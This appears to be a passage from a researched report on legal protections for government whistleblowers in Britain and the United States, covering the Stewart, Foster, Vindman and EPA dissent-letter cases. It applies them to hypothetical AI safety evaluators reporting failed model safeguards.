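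Stewart thought the evacuation "unforgivably bad". The department later held a "lessons learned" exercise, but she declined to take part because she expected a whitewash. She wrote in *Protecting public interest whistleblowers* that she nevertheless took no action until false or misleading statements undermined evidence given to Parliament.

That evidence came from Raphael Marshall, a former FCDO official who told MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee that the department had handled the evacuation chaotically. Dominic Raab, foreign secretary during the evacuation, called Marshall's testimony inaccurate. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, dismissed as "complete nonsense" the claim that he had intervened to prioritize Nowzad, an animal charity. Stewart also read comments describing Marshall as just one relatively junior official.

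In December 2021 Stewart spoke anonymously to BBC *Newsnight* to corroborate his account. In January 2022 a BBC journalist posted on Twitter two images of emails about the Nowzad decision. They showed enough of Stewart's email address to identify her.

The department suspended her while it reviewed her security clearance, then withdrew the clearance. It dismissed her on the ground that there were no roles for her at a suitable grade without clearance (Markson, 2025, *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case*).

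Stewart's lawyers worked unpaid, and she raised money from the public toward their costs. In 2023 the government obtained an order for part of the case to be heard in private on national security grounds. It also asked the tribunal to exclude some of her evidence because of parliamentary privilege, and the Employment Tribunal (2023) removed several paragraphs. The full hearing took place in May 2024, with eight days of evidence and cross-examination. Stewart received the judgment on February 18, 2025, three years after the tweet.

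### The February 2025 judgment

Stewart won two claims and lost two, according to Hall, in *Afghanistan evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case against FCDO*.

| Claim | What the tribunal had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair dismissal (section 98) | Whether the department acted reasonably in dismissing her | Succeeded |
| Withdrawal of clearance | Whether the department penalized her for a protected disclosure | Succeeded |
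| Suspension | Whether the department penalized her for a protected disclosure | Failed |
| Automatic unfair dismissal (section 103A) | Whether the disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal | Failed |

The tribunal found the dismissal unfair because the department had never considered Stewart's argument that she was a whistleblower. Markson (2025) reports in *FCDO whistleblower hopes to get job back* that the tribunal also found the department had done little to find out whether she could take one of the few FCDO roles that need no clearance, or a job elsewhere in the civil service. The tribunal called the initial suspension "unavoidable".

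Stewart lost two of her claims, although many headlines reported a simple victory. She did not establish that the FCDO had dismissed her mainly for blowing the whistle. Different legal tests probably explain why she won on her clearance but lost on this point. A claim about a penalty short of dismissal requires that the disclosure significantly influenced the employer, while automatic unfair dismissal requires that it was the sole or principal reason. The department's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had no clearance. The distinction can also affect compensation, which the law at the time capped for ordinary unfair dismissal but not for automatic unfair dismissal.

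The clearance ruling may be the more useful part for officials who handle secret AI evaluations. The FCDO's barrister argued that whistleblowing rights do not entitle people with a record of leaking to security clearance. Stewart's barrister replied that this would let employers drive "a coach and horses" through the law, because a department could punish almost any official by withdrawing their clearance first. In the United States, the Merit Systems Protection Board cannot review the merits of a clearance decision.

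The tribunal held that it was reasonable for Stewart to go to the BBC because the allegations were already public and ministers were disputing them. It also noted that the BBC was the public service broadcaster. The tribunal found that Stewart reasonably believed she was acting in the public interest. The prime minister and foreign secretary were denying things she believed, from her own work, to be true, and the lives of people who had helped NATO in Afghanistan were potentially at stake.

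James and West's *FCDO whistleblower wins case against government*, a statement by Stewart's solicitors, called this the first ruling of its kind. The ruling does not give officials a general right to brief journalists. Stewart was corroborating a story that Parliament had already heard, and a tribunal could rule differently if an official gave journalists a new story.

Other employment tribunals do not have to follow the ruling, because they are the lowest level of the system and only the Employment Appeal Tribunal and higher courts set precedents that bind them. They may find its reasoning persuasive or ignore it. An appeal could have turned the ruling into binding law or overturned it.

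The tribunal left Stewart's remedy to a later hearing, and the FCDO said it would consider its next steps. No award, settlement or appeal appears to have been made public. The official web page for the case, the Employment Tribunal's *Ms C Stewart v Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2023), lists nothing after September 2023, not even the 2025 judgment, so it may also omit later developments. Stewart, who had already joined Protect's advisory council, said after winning that she hoped to return to the civil service.

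### A misdescribed test and a reckless policy

Evaluators at the AI Security Institute probably have a new parent department, but they remain civil servants, so the Act should still cover them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2026 and is moving most of its responsibilities to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Walker Morris (2026).

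Suppose the institute finds that a model's safeguards failed in 31 of 50 attempts to get help attacking hospital networks. A minister then tells a news conference that the model "passed". An evaluator who ran the tests believes this is false.

A misleading statement is not by itself on the Act's list, so the evaluator needs to connect it to something that is, most plausibly danger to patients. Hospitals that trust the minister may not prepare, and the developer may release the model without fixing it. If the minister knows about the danger, the evaluator could also argue that the minister is deliberately concealing it. In January 2026 Parliament was considering the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which proposed a duty of candor for public officials and an offense of misleading the public. Protect (2026) supported both. Once such an offense is in force, evidence that a minister had knowingly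 misled the public might also qualify as evidence of a crime.

The evaluator should first email a manager with the test result, the minister's words and a request for a correction. This disclosure would probably be protected immediately. It would also meet one of the conditions for going to the press later if the department did nothing.

Going to the press would still be riskier for the evaluator than it was for Stewart. A minister has publicly contradicted the evaluator's findings, as ministers did in her case, but the 31 failures are not public. Revealing them might breach a promise of confidentiality to the developer, which a tribunal would weigh against the evaluator. If the result is classified, revealing it might be a crime. The evaluator's best argument would be that the model is about to reach the public, the department has refused to correct the record, and a brief disclosure can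 warn hospitals without explaining how to defeat the safeguards.

Suppose a colleague accepts that the minister described the result accurately, but thinks that allowing the release is reckless. The colleague has an opinion about a lawful decision and no new information. Unlike the American Act, the British Act does not expressly exclude policy disagreements, but telling a manager "this policy is reckless" would probably not qualify for protection because it does not tend to show anything on the Act's list.

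To make a protected disclosure about a danger, a civil servant who opposes a policy needs facts that indicate the danger. For example, if the government plans to let an AI system dispatch ambulances, a civil servant might find that the system sent no ambulance in 4 of 300 simulated cardiac arrests. At that rate, a service that handles 30 such calls a day would miss one every two or three days. Reporting this to a manager would probably be a protected disclosure, even though the civil servant also opposes the policy.

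An official punished for whistleblowing now has six months to bring most tribunal claims, up from three for events before October 1, 2026. An employee dismissed for whistleblowing can also ask the tribunal to continue their contract until the full hearing, but must currently apply within seven days, which leaves little time to find a lawyer with the security clearance to read the evidence.

### Proposals for reform

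MPs on the Public Accounts Committee found an unsupportive whistleblowing culture in the civil service and criticized slow progress on their 2016 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs call on civil service to create ‘speak up’ environment*. In response to the Stewart judgment, Protect called for an independent statutory commissioner with broad powers to investigate whistleblowing in the civil service. With such a commissioner, an official could take a warning outside the department without going to the press.

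In July 2025, peers debating the Employment Rights Bill considered a wider version of the idea, an amendment to create an Office of the Whistleblower for all workers. The office would have set minimum standards for employers, enforced them and run an independent reporting service (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Rights Bill Debate*, 2025). The House of Lords also added a duty on employers to investigate disclosures, which Protect (2025) urged the government to keep, but neither the office nor the duty became law.

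The government opened its own consultation on October 12, 2026. It closes on January 8, 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke expects a response in 2027 and notes that the government has set no date for any change. The proposals include:

- a duty on all public employers, and private ones with 50 or more staff, to maintain whistleblowing procedures and follow up disclosures;
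- clarifying whether the existing categories of wrongdoing adequately cover AI risks;
- dropping the requirement that workers reasonably believe information is substantially true before they take it to a prescribed person;
- giving dismissed whistleblowers 14 days instead of seven to ask a tribunal to preserve their contracts.

An independent office is not among the main proposals that Osborne Clarke lists. With a category for AI risks, the evaluator could report a failed safeguard without having to classify it as a danger to health. The wording would matter, because a category limited to AI that breaks the law would exclude most of the policies that worry officials. The lower standard of belief would suit early warnings based on incomplete evidence, but an evaluator could use it only if the government also named a prescribed person to receive warnings about AI.

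## Going to Congress or Parliament

An official who has failed to persuade managers may want to warn legislators directly, because they can withhold the department's money, change the law and question its leaders in public. American law gives federal employees a right to do so. British officials normally speak to Parliament only on behalf of their ministers, who can decide which official appears.

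### The American right to inform Congress

In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt forbade federal employees to lobby Congress in their own interest except through their department heads. Three years later President Taft also barred them from answering congressional requests for information without permission. Representative James Lloyd objected that Congress would learn only what cabinet officers chose to reveal. Opponents replied that discipline would collapse if staff could bypass their superiors. Congress sided with Lloyd and passed the Lloyd-La Follette Act in 1912. The current version, the U.S. Code's *Employees' right to petition Congress* (2023), provides that employees' right to give information to either house, a committee or a member "may not be interfered with or denied".

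The 1912 law contains no penalty, and courts have held that employees cannot sue under it. Congress added a penalty through its yearly spending laws. In 1971 the postmaster general ordered postal staff to send all official business with Congress through one office, and Congress responded by cutting off the salary of any postal manager who blocked staff from contacting Congress. It extended the rule to the whole government in 1997. The rule bars agencies from paying an official who prevents an employee from contacting Congress about the agency's work, threatens to do so, or punishes the employee for it. Agencies may still require staff to report their contacts with Congress.

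A companion rule bars agencies from spending money to enforce a confidentiality agreement unless the agreement states that it does not override the right to inform Congress. An AI evaluator asked to sign one should check that it includes this statement.

An employee punished for giving information to Congress needs the Whistleblower Protection Act to get the job back, and the Act applies only if the information reveals one of the wrongs it lists. An evaluator who tells a senator that software for a water plant failed its safety test can probably bring a retaliation complaint, but one who sends an ordinary benchmark score may have no way to enforce the right to send it.

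### Richard Foster and the Medicare estimates

The best-known dispute over these rules began with cost estimates for a 2003 bill to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Some conservatives agreed to support the bill only after being promised that it would cost no more than $400 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the figure at $395 billion. Richard Foster, Medicare's chief actuary and a career civil servant, estimated in June that a similar version would cost $551 billion, according to PBS (2004). He estimated that the final law would cost $534 billion, 35 percent more than the estimate Congress used.

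Several members of Congress and their staff asked Foster for estimates. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services--Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004), a legal opinion by Congress's audit agency, describes how Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency, stopped Foster from answering. In June an assistant acting for Scully told Foster not to respond to the House Ways and Means Committee, and warned that "the consequences of insubordination are extremely severe". Scully told a committee aide that he would fire Foster "so fast his head would spin" if Foster released certain information. Foster obeyed, but gave similar analyses to the White House budget office. The bill passed narrowly, and President George W. Bush signed it in December.

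When Foster testified about the threat in March 2004, Charles Rangel, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill would have died if Foster's estimate had been public (Government Executive's *Medicare actuary details threats over estimates* (2004)). That is plausible given the close vote, but Foster's estimate was one of two competing forecasts. California Healthline's *CMS Chief Actuary Says White House Had His Cost Estimates* reports that the budget office's director still called $395 billion the best estimate at the same hearing. The drug benefit cost much less than either office had predicted. Still, members voted without a forecast that several of them had requested and the White House already had.

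Government lawyers disagreed about whether Scully had broken the law. Maskell (2004), in the Congressional Research Service memorandum *Agency Prohibiting a Federal Officer from Providing Accurate Cost Information*, argued that agencies may choose who speaks for them but may not stop employees from giving Congress truthful information. A month later, the Justice Department's *Authority of Agency Officials to Prohibit Employees From Providing Information to Congress* (2004) reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that Congress cannot take away the president's constitutional power to supervise executive branch staff. It also argued that executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential, generally covers estimates prepared for internal use.

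In September, GAO sided with the employees. It reasoned that the administration had announced its Medicare plan before members asked for the estimates, so Foster's figures were not part of the decision about what to propose. It also reasoned that the members had asked him for data, not for the administration's position. GAO concluded that HHS could not lawfully have paid Scully for the period between his first order to Foster and his departure from the agency, and advised HHS to recover the money. GAO could not enforce its advice, and there is no public sign that HHS complied.

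Foster stayed until he retired in 2013, and told KFF Health News in *Retiring Medicare Actuary Reflects On The Politics Of Health Care Spending* that the experience had been "pretty awful". Maskell thought Foster had broken no rule by following the usual advice to obey an order first and challenge it later. Because Foster obeyed, he kept his job, but Congress did not get the estimate until after the vote.

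### Secret information

The right to inform Congress is weakest for classified information. In 1998 the Senate considered a bill that would have let intelligence employees take evidence of misconduct straight to Congress. The Justice Department objected that any employee with access to secrets could then decide how and when to share them. Congress instead passed a law requiring intelligence employees to go to their inspector general first.

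An evaluator with a classified AI result is also safer going first to an inspector general, who can establish which committee may receive the result and arrange its delivery. The intelligence committees have cleared staff and secure rooms, which an ordinary member's office lacks. An evaluator who describes the result to that office by phone or email could lose their security clearance and possibly be prosecuted.

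### Alexander Vindman's testimony

Foster was ordered to keep quiet, but Alexander Vindman received conflicting demands from Congress and the White House. Vindman, an Army lieutenant colonel working for the National Security Council, listened to the July 2019 call in which President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. He reported his concerns to the council's lawyers. The White House announced that it would not cooperate with the House's impeachment inquiry, but the House subpoenaed Vindman that October. He testified in private and then, in November, on television.

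During the inquiry, the Justice Department's *Attempted Exclusion of Agency Counsel from Congressional Depositions of Agency Employees* declared that subpoenas requiring employees to appear without their agency's lawyers were invalid. A witness who receives such a subpoena has to choose between obeying Congress and obeying the executive branch before a court has ruled on which is right.

On February 7, 2020, two days after the Senate acquitted Trump, guards escorted Vindman out of the White House. The administration also removed his twin brother Yevgeny, a lawyer at the council, who had not testified. Trump called Alexander "very insubordinate", but the national security adviser denied that the removals were retaliation. Alexander kept his rank but retired that July, which his lawyer blamed on a campaign of bullying. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had retaliated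 against Yevgeny.

A president has wide freedom to choose White House staff, so it is hard for an official there to keep a post after testifying. Vindman's evidence reached Congress and the public, but he lost his place in the discussions about Ukraine.

### Speaking for the minister in Britain

British officials who appear before Parliament follow the Osmotherly Rules, currently set out in the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014). Select committees are groups of MPs or peers who examine the work of government. Officials speak to them "on behalf of their Ministers and under their directions". They may explain a policy and give the facts behind it, but should avoid discussing its merits or revealing the advice they gave ministers.

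A Commons committee can send for "persons, papers and records", and if a minister refuses to send a particular official, it can order that person to attend. Only the whole House of Commons can punish a refusal, however, and a government with a majority can usually prevent that. An official who attends under such an order is still subject to the minister's instructions. The Osmotherly Rules are the government's own, and Parliament has never accepted them, according to the Institute for Government's *The updated guidance on the Osmotherly Rules*.

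Committees usually settle for what ministers offer. In April 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee was investigating the security vetting of Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. The Foreign Office declined to send Ian Collard, who had run its security team, and offered written answers instead. The committee's chair said she was satisfied with the reasons (GDN Online's *Key figure in Mandelson vetting row will not give evidence before MPs*).

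The Cabinet Office makes an exception for the official in charge of a major government project. That official can tell a committee if a minister made a change that affected the project's cost or timetable, and what advice the official gave about it. For example, if a minister ordered an AI system into service two months before its safety tests were due to finish, the official in charge could tell MPs.

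A committee can also receive classified documents. Under the rules, classification alone is not a reason to withhold a document, but a minister must personally approve the release of anything marked "secret" or "top secret". An official at the AI Security Institute would need the minister's permission to show MPs a test result marked "secret", even if the result embarrassed the minister.

### Raphael Marshall and Josie Stewart

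Former officials have more freedom because they no longer represent a minister. Raphael Marshall had left the FCDO before he sent the Foreign Affairs Committee about 40 pages on the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. He estimated that between 75,000 and 150,000 people had asked for help under the scheme he worked on, and that fewer than 5 percent had received any. He wrote that on one afternoon he was the only person dealing with the scheme's inbox. The committee published his evidence in December 2021 and drew on it in a highly critical report the following May, nine months after the evacuation ended. Marshall helped MPs work out who was responsible, but his evidence came too late to change how the department ran the evacuation.

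Parliamentary privilege protected what Marshall told the committee. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 bars courts from questioning what people say in Parliament, so nobody could successfully sue him over his evidence. Cabinet Office rules also forbid departments to discipline a serving official for giving evidence to a committee, and the House could treat such discipline as contempt.

The same privilege restricted the evidence of Josie Stewart, who was still a civil servant when she backed Marshall's account in a BBC interview. She later challenged her dismissal at a tribunal, and her witness statement referred to what ministers and officials had told committees about Kabul. The FCDO objected. In the Employment Tribunals (2023) ruling that November, Judge F. Spencer ordered Stewart to delete four paragraphs and most of a fifth. One covered then foreign secretary Dominic Raab's statement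 to MPs that he was content with the effort in the department's crisis center. Another quoted the national security adviser calling the evacuation a "qualified success".

Stewart's barrister argued that she was only reporting what people had said and what she had believed. Spencer held that Stewart was still questioning their evidence, because she wanted the tribunal to understand that it was misleading. The FCDO would then have had to defend that evidence as accurate, which would have drawn the tribunal into a dispute about proceedings in Parliament. Spencer also rejected the argument that modern whistleblowing law overrides the Bill of Rights.

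The ruling did limited damage to Stewart's own case. Spencer let her rely on what ministers had said outside Parliament, which was central to her explanation for going to the BBC. She won two of her four claims in 2025. But Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, warned that Parliament could become a "no-go zone for whistleblowers", because civil servants who took a concern to MPs might be unable to defend their jobs.

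That risk is greatest for an official whose only disclosure was to a committee. To win, the official would have to show that they reasonably believed their evidence was substantially true, and the department would want to dispute this. Privilege could prevent both sides from making their case. The tribunal in Spencer did not have to decide what happens when privileged evidence is essential to a claim, and its ruling does not bind other tribunals. An official can reduce the risk by first emailing the same facts to a manager, because the email is not a proceeding in Parliament and a tribunal could examine it.

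### Taking AI test results to legislators

In the United States, an evaluator at the government's AI testing center could use the right to inform Congress to share results despite the June 2026 halt on publishing evaluations. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A result about a military system would be relevant to the armed services committees. A disputed sale of AI chips would be relevant to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, which handle export controls.

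The evaluator should send a finished result, such as "the safeguards failed in 31 of 50 trials", and leave out internal advice about what the president should do. GAO's reasoning in Foster's case supports sharing data, but advice is much more likely to be privileged. The administration could still rely on the Justice Department's broader view, and its privilege claim would be stronger over officials who move from the center to the White House.

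Maskell notes that courts have generally not treated laws protecting confidential company data as barring disclosure to Congress unless those laws say so. But the cases he cites concerned agencies handing over information, so an employee acting alone should get legal advice first. The 1912 right does not cover contractors, including most national laboratory staff.

An evaluator can tell committee staff the title and date of an unclassified report so that the chair can formally request it and, if necessary, subpoena it. A single member has less leverage than a committee. According to POGO, the Justice Department has advised agencies that whether to answer individual members depends on the circumstances.

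A new Congress takes office in January 2027. The majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, who largely control hearings and subpoenas, and committees may gain new members and staff. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, which would include the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An official who briefed a committee in the autumn should check in January that someone there still has the evidence and intends to use it. Waiting for a friendlier chair makes sense if the evidence concerns a long-running program, but not if it concerns a model due out in December.

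A British evaluator depends more on MPs asking the right question. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has examined AI policy, though MPs may reorganize it now that the government has abolished the department it oversees. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy could examine the danger of AI-assisted attacks. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see highly classified material, would be better suited to examine a secret result about the intelligence agencies' work.

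An official witness who knows how often a model's safeguards failed must not mislead a committee that asks, but should decline to say whether the minister was reckless to allow the model's release. An evaluator who contacts an MP privately is not speaking for the minister and might not be protected by parliamentary privilege. MPs are "prescribed persons" under whistleblowing law, but only for subjects within another listed body's remit, so including them does not extend the list's coverage to AI safety.

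## Signing a public letter with colleagues

Officials who warn a watchdog or a legislator usually act alone, but in the summer of 2025 hundreds of US government employees signed open letters criticizing how the Trump administration was running their agencies. The Foreign Office staff had addressed their letter about Gaza to a minister, while the American signers also wanted the public to read theirs. Many of their complaints were about policy, which the Whistleblower Protection Act often does not cover, so the signers' protection depends largely on the First Amendment.

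### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish its employees for what they say, though it protects them less than other citizens. The basic test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Marvin Pickering, an Illinois teacher, wrote to a newspaper criticizing how the school board raised and spent money, and the board fired him. The Supreme Court ruled for Pickering, holding that courts must weigh an employee's interest in commenting, as a citizen, on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running public services efficiently. Some of his figures were wrong, but nobody had shown that he misstated them knowingly or recklessly, and the letter had not interfered with his teaching.

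*Connick v. Myers* (1983) narrowed what counts as public concern. Sheila Myers, a New Orleans prosecutor angry about a transfer, gave colleagues a questionnaire about transfers, morale and trust in their supervisors. Her boss fired her. The Court found that only one question, about pressure to work on political campaigns, concerned the public. It upheld the dismissal and said her boss did not have to wait for the questionnaire to disrupt the office.

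In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, said his supervisors had punished him for writing them a memo about serious errors in a police affidavit. The Court ruled against him, 5–4, because writing such memos was one of his duties. Oddly, this means that a government AI evaluator has no First Amendment protection for an official report that a model is dangerous, but may have it for an open letter signed off duty.

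Signing in a personal capacity therefore matters a great deal. Signers should use their own time and devices and not claim to speak for the agency. Even then, an agency may win under the Pickering test if it shows that the letter damaged its work or was likely to. That is easier to show for a press officer or a senior adviser than for a laboratory scientist.

### Five letters in one summer

Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published the first letter, the Bethesda Declaration. Its name echoes the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 letter against COVID-19 lockdowns that the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had helped write. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) followed with their own letters.

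| Agency and date in 2025 | Main demands or complaints | Signers | Agency's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, June 9 | Restore grants cut for political reasons; rehire essential staff | More than 300, about 90 of them named | The director disputed the claims but called respectful dissent productive | Most faced no action; one spent about six months on paid leave and returned |
| EPA, June 30 | Stop ignoring scientific evidence and dismantling research | About 270 at first, roughly 160 of them named | Leave for nearly all the named staff, then an investigation | Dismissals, unpaid suspensions and reprimands, now in litigation |
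| NASA, July 21 | Halt planned cuts; protect independent safety checks | Nearly 300 current and former staff, fewer than half named | NASA said it would not compromise on safety | No discipline |
| NSF, late July | Protect the agency from mass grant cancellations, dismissals and budget cuts | 149, only one named publicly | No action against signers | No discipline |
| FEMA, August 25 | Make FEMA an independent agency; protect staff from political dismissal | About 190, of whom 36 were named | Paid leave for named staff still at the agency | Reinstated in April 2026 after about eight months |

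PEER (2026) reported the outcomes at the five agencies. It represents some of the dismissed EPA staff, so it has an interest in making the EPA look unusually harsh. But it acknowledges that the other agencies took no action or reversed any they had taken.

The lack of discipline at the NSF is weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems. NSF staff had planned to publish a declaration on July 14 but shelved it after the EPA put its own signers on leave, according to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Betanzo v. EPA Complaint* (2026). They later sent a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. The published copy named only the local union president, so managers had almost no one to discipline.

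In December 2025, FEMA briefly reinstated 14 employees who had signed a public letter and then put them back on leave, Common Dreams reported. The government paid these disaster specialists for about eight months while they were not working.

### What the EPA did to its signers

The EPA letter, the "Declaration of Dissent", went to the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, and to Congress. It accused the agency of contradicting its own scientists, issuing misleading and partisan statements, and creating a "culture of fear". The signers said they had written it in their personal capacity, on their own time and without agency resources, although the published list of names included some of their job titles.

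The agency's ethics office found no problem with the letter. Its director, Justina Fugh, wrote on July 1 that the signers were "simply exercising their first amendment rights", according to emails published in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’* (Bogardus, 2026). The next day Nate Nichols, an EPA employment lawyer, applied the Pickering test and concluded that the First Amendment probably protected the letter. He advised the agency to avoid any action that might look like retaliation against the signers. *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that at least three political appointees had received the advice by that night, though it is unclear whether they read it.

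On July 3 the EPA put about 140 signers on leave. Zeldin announced a "ZERO tolerance policy" for staff who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda, and accused the signers of using their official titles to spread misinformation. Stand Up for Science, the advocacy group that had helped organize the letter, removed the names from its website, but officials recovered them from a web archive.

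Investigators then searched signers' work computers and email accounts. They also made signers complete a survey about whether they had used government resources to view or sign the letter, and warned that anyone who refused could lose their job. On August 28 Nichols again advised against dismissals. The EPA began firing people the next day, according to Kaeding, of Wisconsin Public Radio. Two of those fired were biologists at a laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota. They say in their lawsuit that the investigation found they had not used work resources to sign and that signing had not interfered with their jobs.

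The EPA charged signers with "Conduct Unbecoming of a Federal Employee", which can cover behavior that breaks no ethics rule. In one dismissal notice, the agency acknowledged that the employee had a clean disciplinary record and a recent "Distinguished" rating. But it argued that conduct like the employee's could harm morale and discipline, that the job required "alignment with the Agency's communication strategies", and that the employee had not supplied enough evidence for the letter's claims.

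Legal Planet's *Violations of Free Speech at EPA* compares these reasons to the ones Pickering's school board gave. The board had also complained of damage to reputations and discipline, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. But courts now give employers more room to act on reasonable predictions of disruption. The EPA's case is probably strongest against staff who spoke for the agency in public and weakest against laboratory scientists.

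An agency spokesperson said that the EPA could not fulfill its mission if it tolerated staff who misrepresented its actions to the public. The press office described Nichols's email as preliminary legal advice about the risk of a lawsuit that did not address any individual signer. Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an employment lawyer whom Bogardus interviewed, thought the internal emails would help the fired employees but not guarantee them a win. A signer who used a work computer, for example, might have broken a different rule.

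### How many people the EPA punished

Sources disagree about almost every number in the case. A letter from 22 senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives about 270 signers, while Government Executive's *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups* (2026) gives more than 600. The smaller number is from the day the dissent letter appeared, and more people signed afterwards, most of them anonymously. The EPA first said that it had put 139 people on leave, but by mid-July its figure was 160.

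The total number of dismissals is probably between 15 and 20. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* reported the union's count of nine fired probationary employees (recent hires in a trial period) and six longer-serving staff facing removal. By spring 2026 the union had reversed those figures, counting six probationary employees and nine others. Its count of six probationary employees is too low, because seven have since sued. The senators count 20 dismissals, including seven probationary employees. Common Dreams' figure of 160 mistakenly includes employees who were put on leave.

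The dismissal dates differ partly because the EPA could fire probationary staff immediately in August, but had to give longer-serving employees notice and a chance to reply. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* dates all the dismissals to early October, which fits only the longer-serving employees.

Unpaid suspensions are harder to count. The union said in September 2025 that about 100 people had received two-week suspensions, but in its 2026 tally it reported only that more than 50 had served them. The agency may have reduced some penalties to reprimands. The senators' figure of more than 140 suspensions probably includes people who were only put on paid leave or reprimanded.

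### Appeals without a ruling

Six of the fired employees, each with at least ten years at the EPA, appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) on December 3, 2025. They include an epidemiologist, a lawyer and a coordinator of hazardous waste cleanups. In PEER's *EPA Employees Challenge Firings for Signing Dissent Letter* (2025), their lawyers argue that the agency violated the First Amendment, retaliated against them for their perceived politics and punished them more harshly than other signers. Other signers have complained to the Office of Special Counsel.

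Elin Warn Betanzo, a drinking water engineer who had helped uncover the lead contamination in Flint, Michigan, filed the first of three federal lawsuits in June 2026. She was a part-time member of a council whose job was to give the EPA independent advice. The EPA suspended her without pay for six months and then dismissed her, saying it had decided to "reset membership". She says in her complaint that she was the only member the agency removed early. The seven probationary employees filed the other two suits on June 30, with three employees suing in Washington and four in Illinois, according to The Daily Signal's *Deep State Strikes, as EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue*.

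Zeldin testified in April 2026 that he had "acted on the advice of counsel". In July, senior House Democrats accused him of misleading them and demanded the agency's internal records (Borst, 2026, *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters*). The legal advice that has become public recommended the opposite of what he did, though he may have received other advice.

Neither the MSPB nor any court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether the punishments were lawful. The signers who sued also face a dispute about whether federal employees can take free-speech claims straight to court. That question is before the Supreme Court in a case about limits on what immigration judges may say in public. *Cross-Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), filed on the judges' side, argues that the Court has accepted such a challenge before.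 *‘Gagged’ immigration judges return to Supreme Court, asserting ‘First Amendment black hole’* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the judges returned to the Court in November because, they said, an earlier decision in the case had left courts in different regions divided. A ruling for the government could end some of the EPA lawsuits before a judge considers whether the law protected the letter.

### Why the agencies reacted differently

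The difference most likely arose because agency leaders made different choices, since the letters were similar. All five criticized the administration's management of an agency and warned of harm to the public, and the NIH and NASA letters were about as blunt as the EPA's. Bhattacharya had made his name by signing a dissenting letter and would have looked inconsistent if he had fired people for doing the same. Zeldin treated the EPA letter as sabotage before anyone had investigated it.

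Weak job protection helps explain which employees the EPA fired, but not why it fired any, since the other agencies also had probationary staff. Probationary employees had no right to appeal their dismissal to the MSPB, and their lawyers argue that the EPA singled them out for that reason. Most longer-serving signers received a lighter penalty. Employees can appeal a suspension directly to the MSPB only if it lasts more than 14 days, so the EPA's two-week suspensions were just short enough to rule out a direct appeal.

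The agency had also ended most of its union contracts, which removed the usual way to challenge discipline. In a September 2026 lawsuit, the union alleged that the EPA did this partly to make it easier to punish the signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

The punishments probably discouraged others. Warn Betanzo's complaint cites a survey of more than 11,000 federal employees in late 2025, in which 22.5 percent were confident they could report suspected lawbreaking without retaliation, down from 71.9 percent in a similar survey the year before. The government-wide fall must have other causes too, such as mass layoffs, but at the EPA only 3.5 percent were confident, the second-lowest share of any agency.

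### Did the letters change anything?

There is little sign that any agency changed a policy because of its staff's letter. Less than three weeks after EPA staff objected in their letter to the dismantling of the agency's research office, Zeldin announced that he would close it. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the deep cuts the administration had proposed for NASA and the NSF, as staff at both agencies had wanted, but members of both parties had begun drafting budgets without the deepest cuts before those letters appeared. A bipartisan House bill to make FEMA independent also predated the FEMA letter by a month.

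The letters drew attention, but much of it went to the treatment of the signers rather than to drinking water or chemical safety. The EPA's press office received 29 inquiries between July 4 and July 7, just after the agency put the signers on leave, and members of Congress repeatedly wrote to Zeldin in response to the punishments.

### A letter from AI evaluators

Suppose 25 of 30 evaluators at the US government's AI testing center sign an open letter against the halt on publishing their results. The halt is a matter of public concern, and the signers could ask the center to resume publication without revealing anything confidential. The letter would show that the objection does not come from one disgruntled employee. But readers could not see the test results behind the objection, and if the same test worried all 25 signers, their signatures would not be independent evidence.

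Naming a model that failed would make the letter more persuasive, but also riskier. The result might be classified or belong to the developer. The government could also argue that reporting such results is part of the evaluators' job, and that under *Garcetti* the First Amendment therefore doesn't protect them.

The center could make a better argument about disruption than the EPA did. Developers lend it unreleased models voluntarily, and some might stop if its staff campaigned in public. If managers responded as FEMA's did, they would put 25 of the 30 evaluators on leave for eight months. Several generations of models could come out in that time with hardly anyone in government to test them, and the remaining testers would be those least worried about the results.

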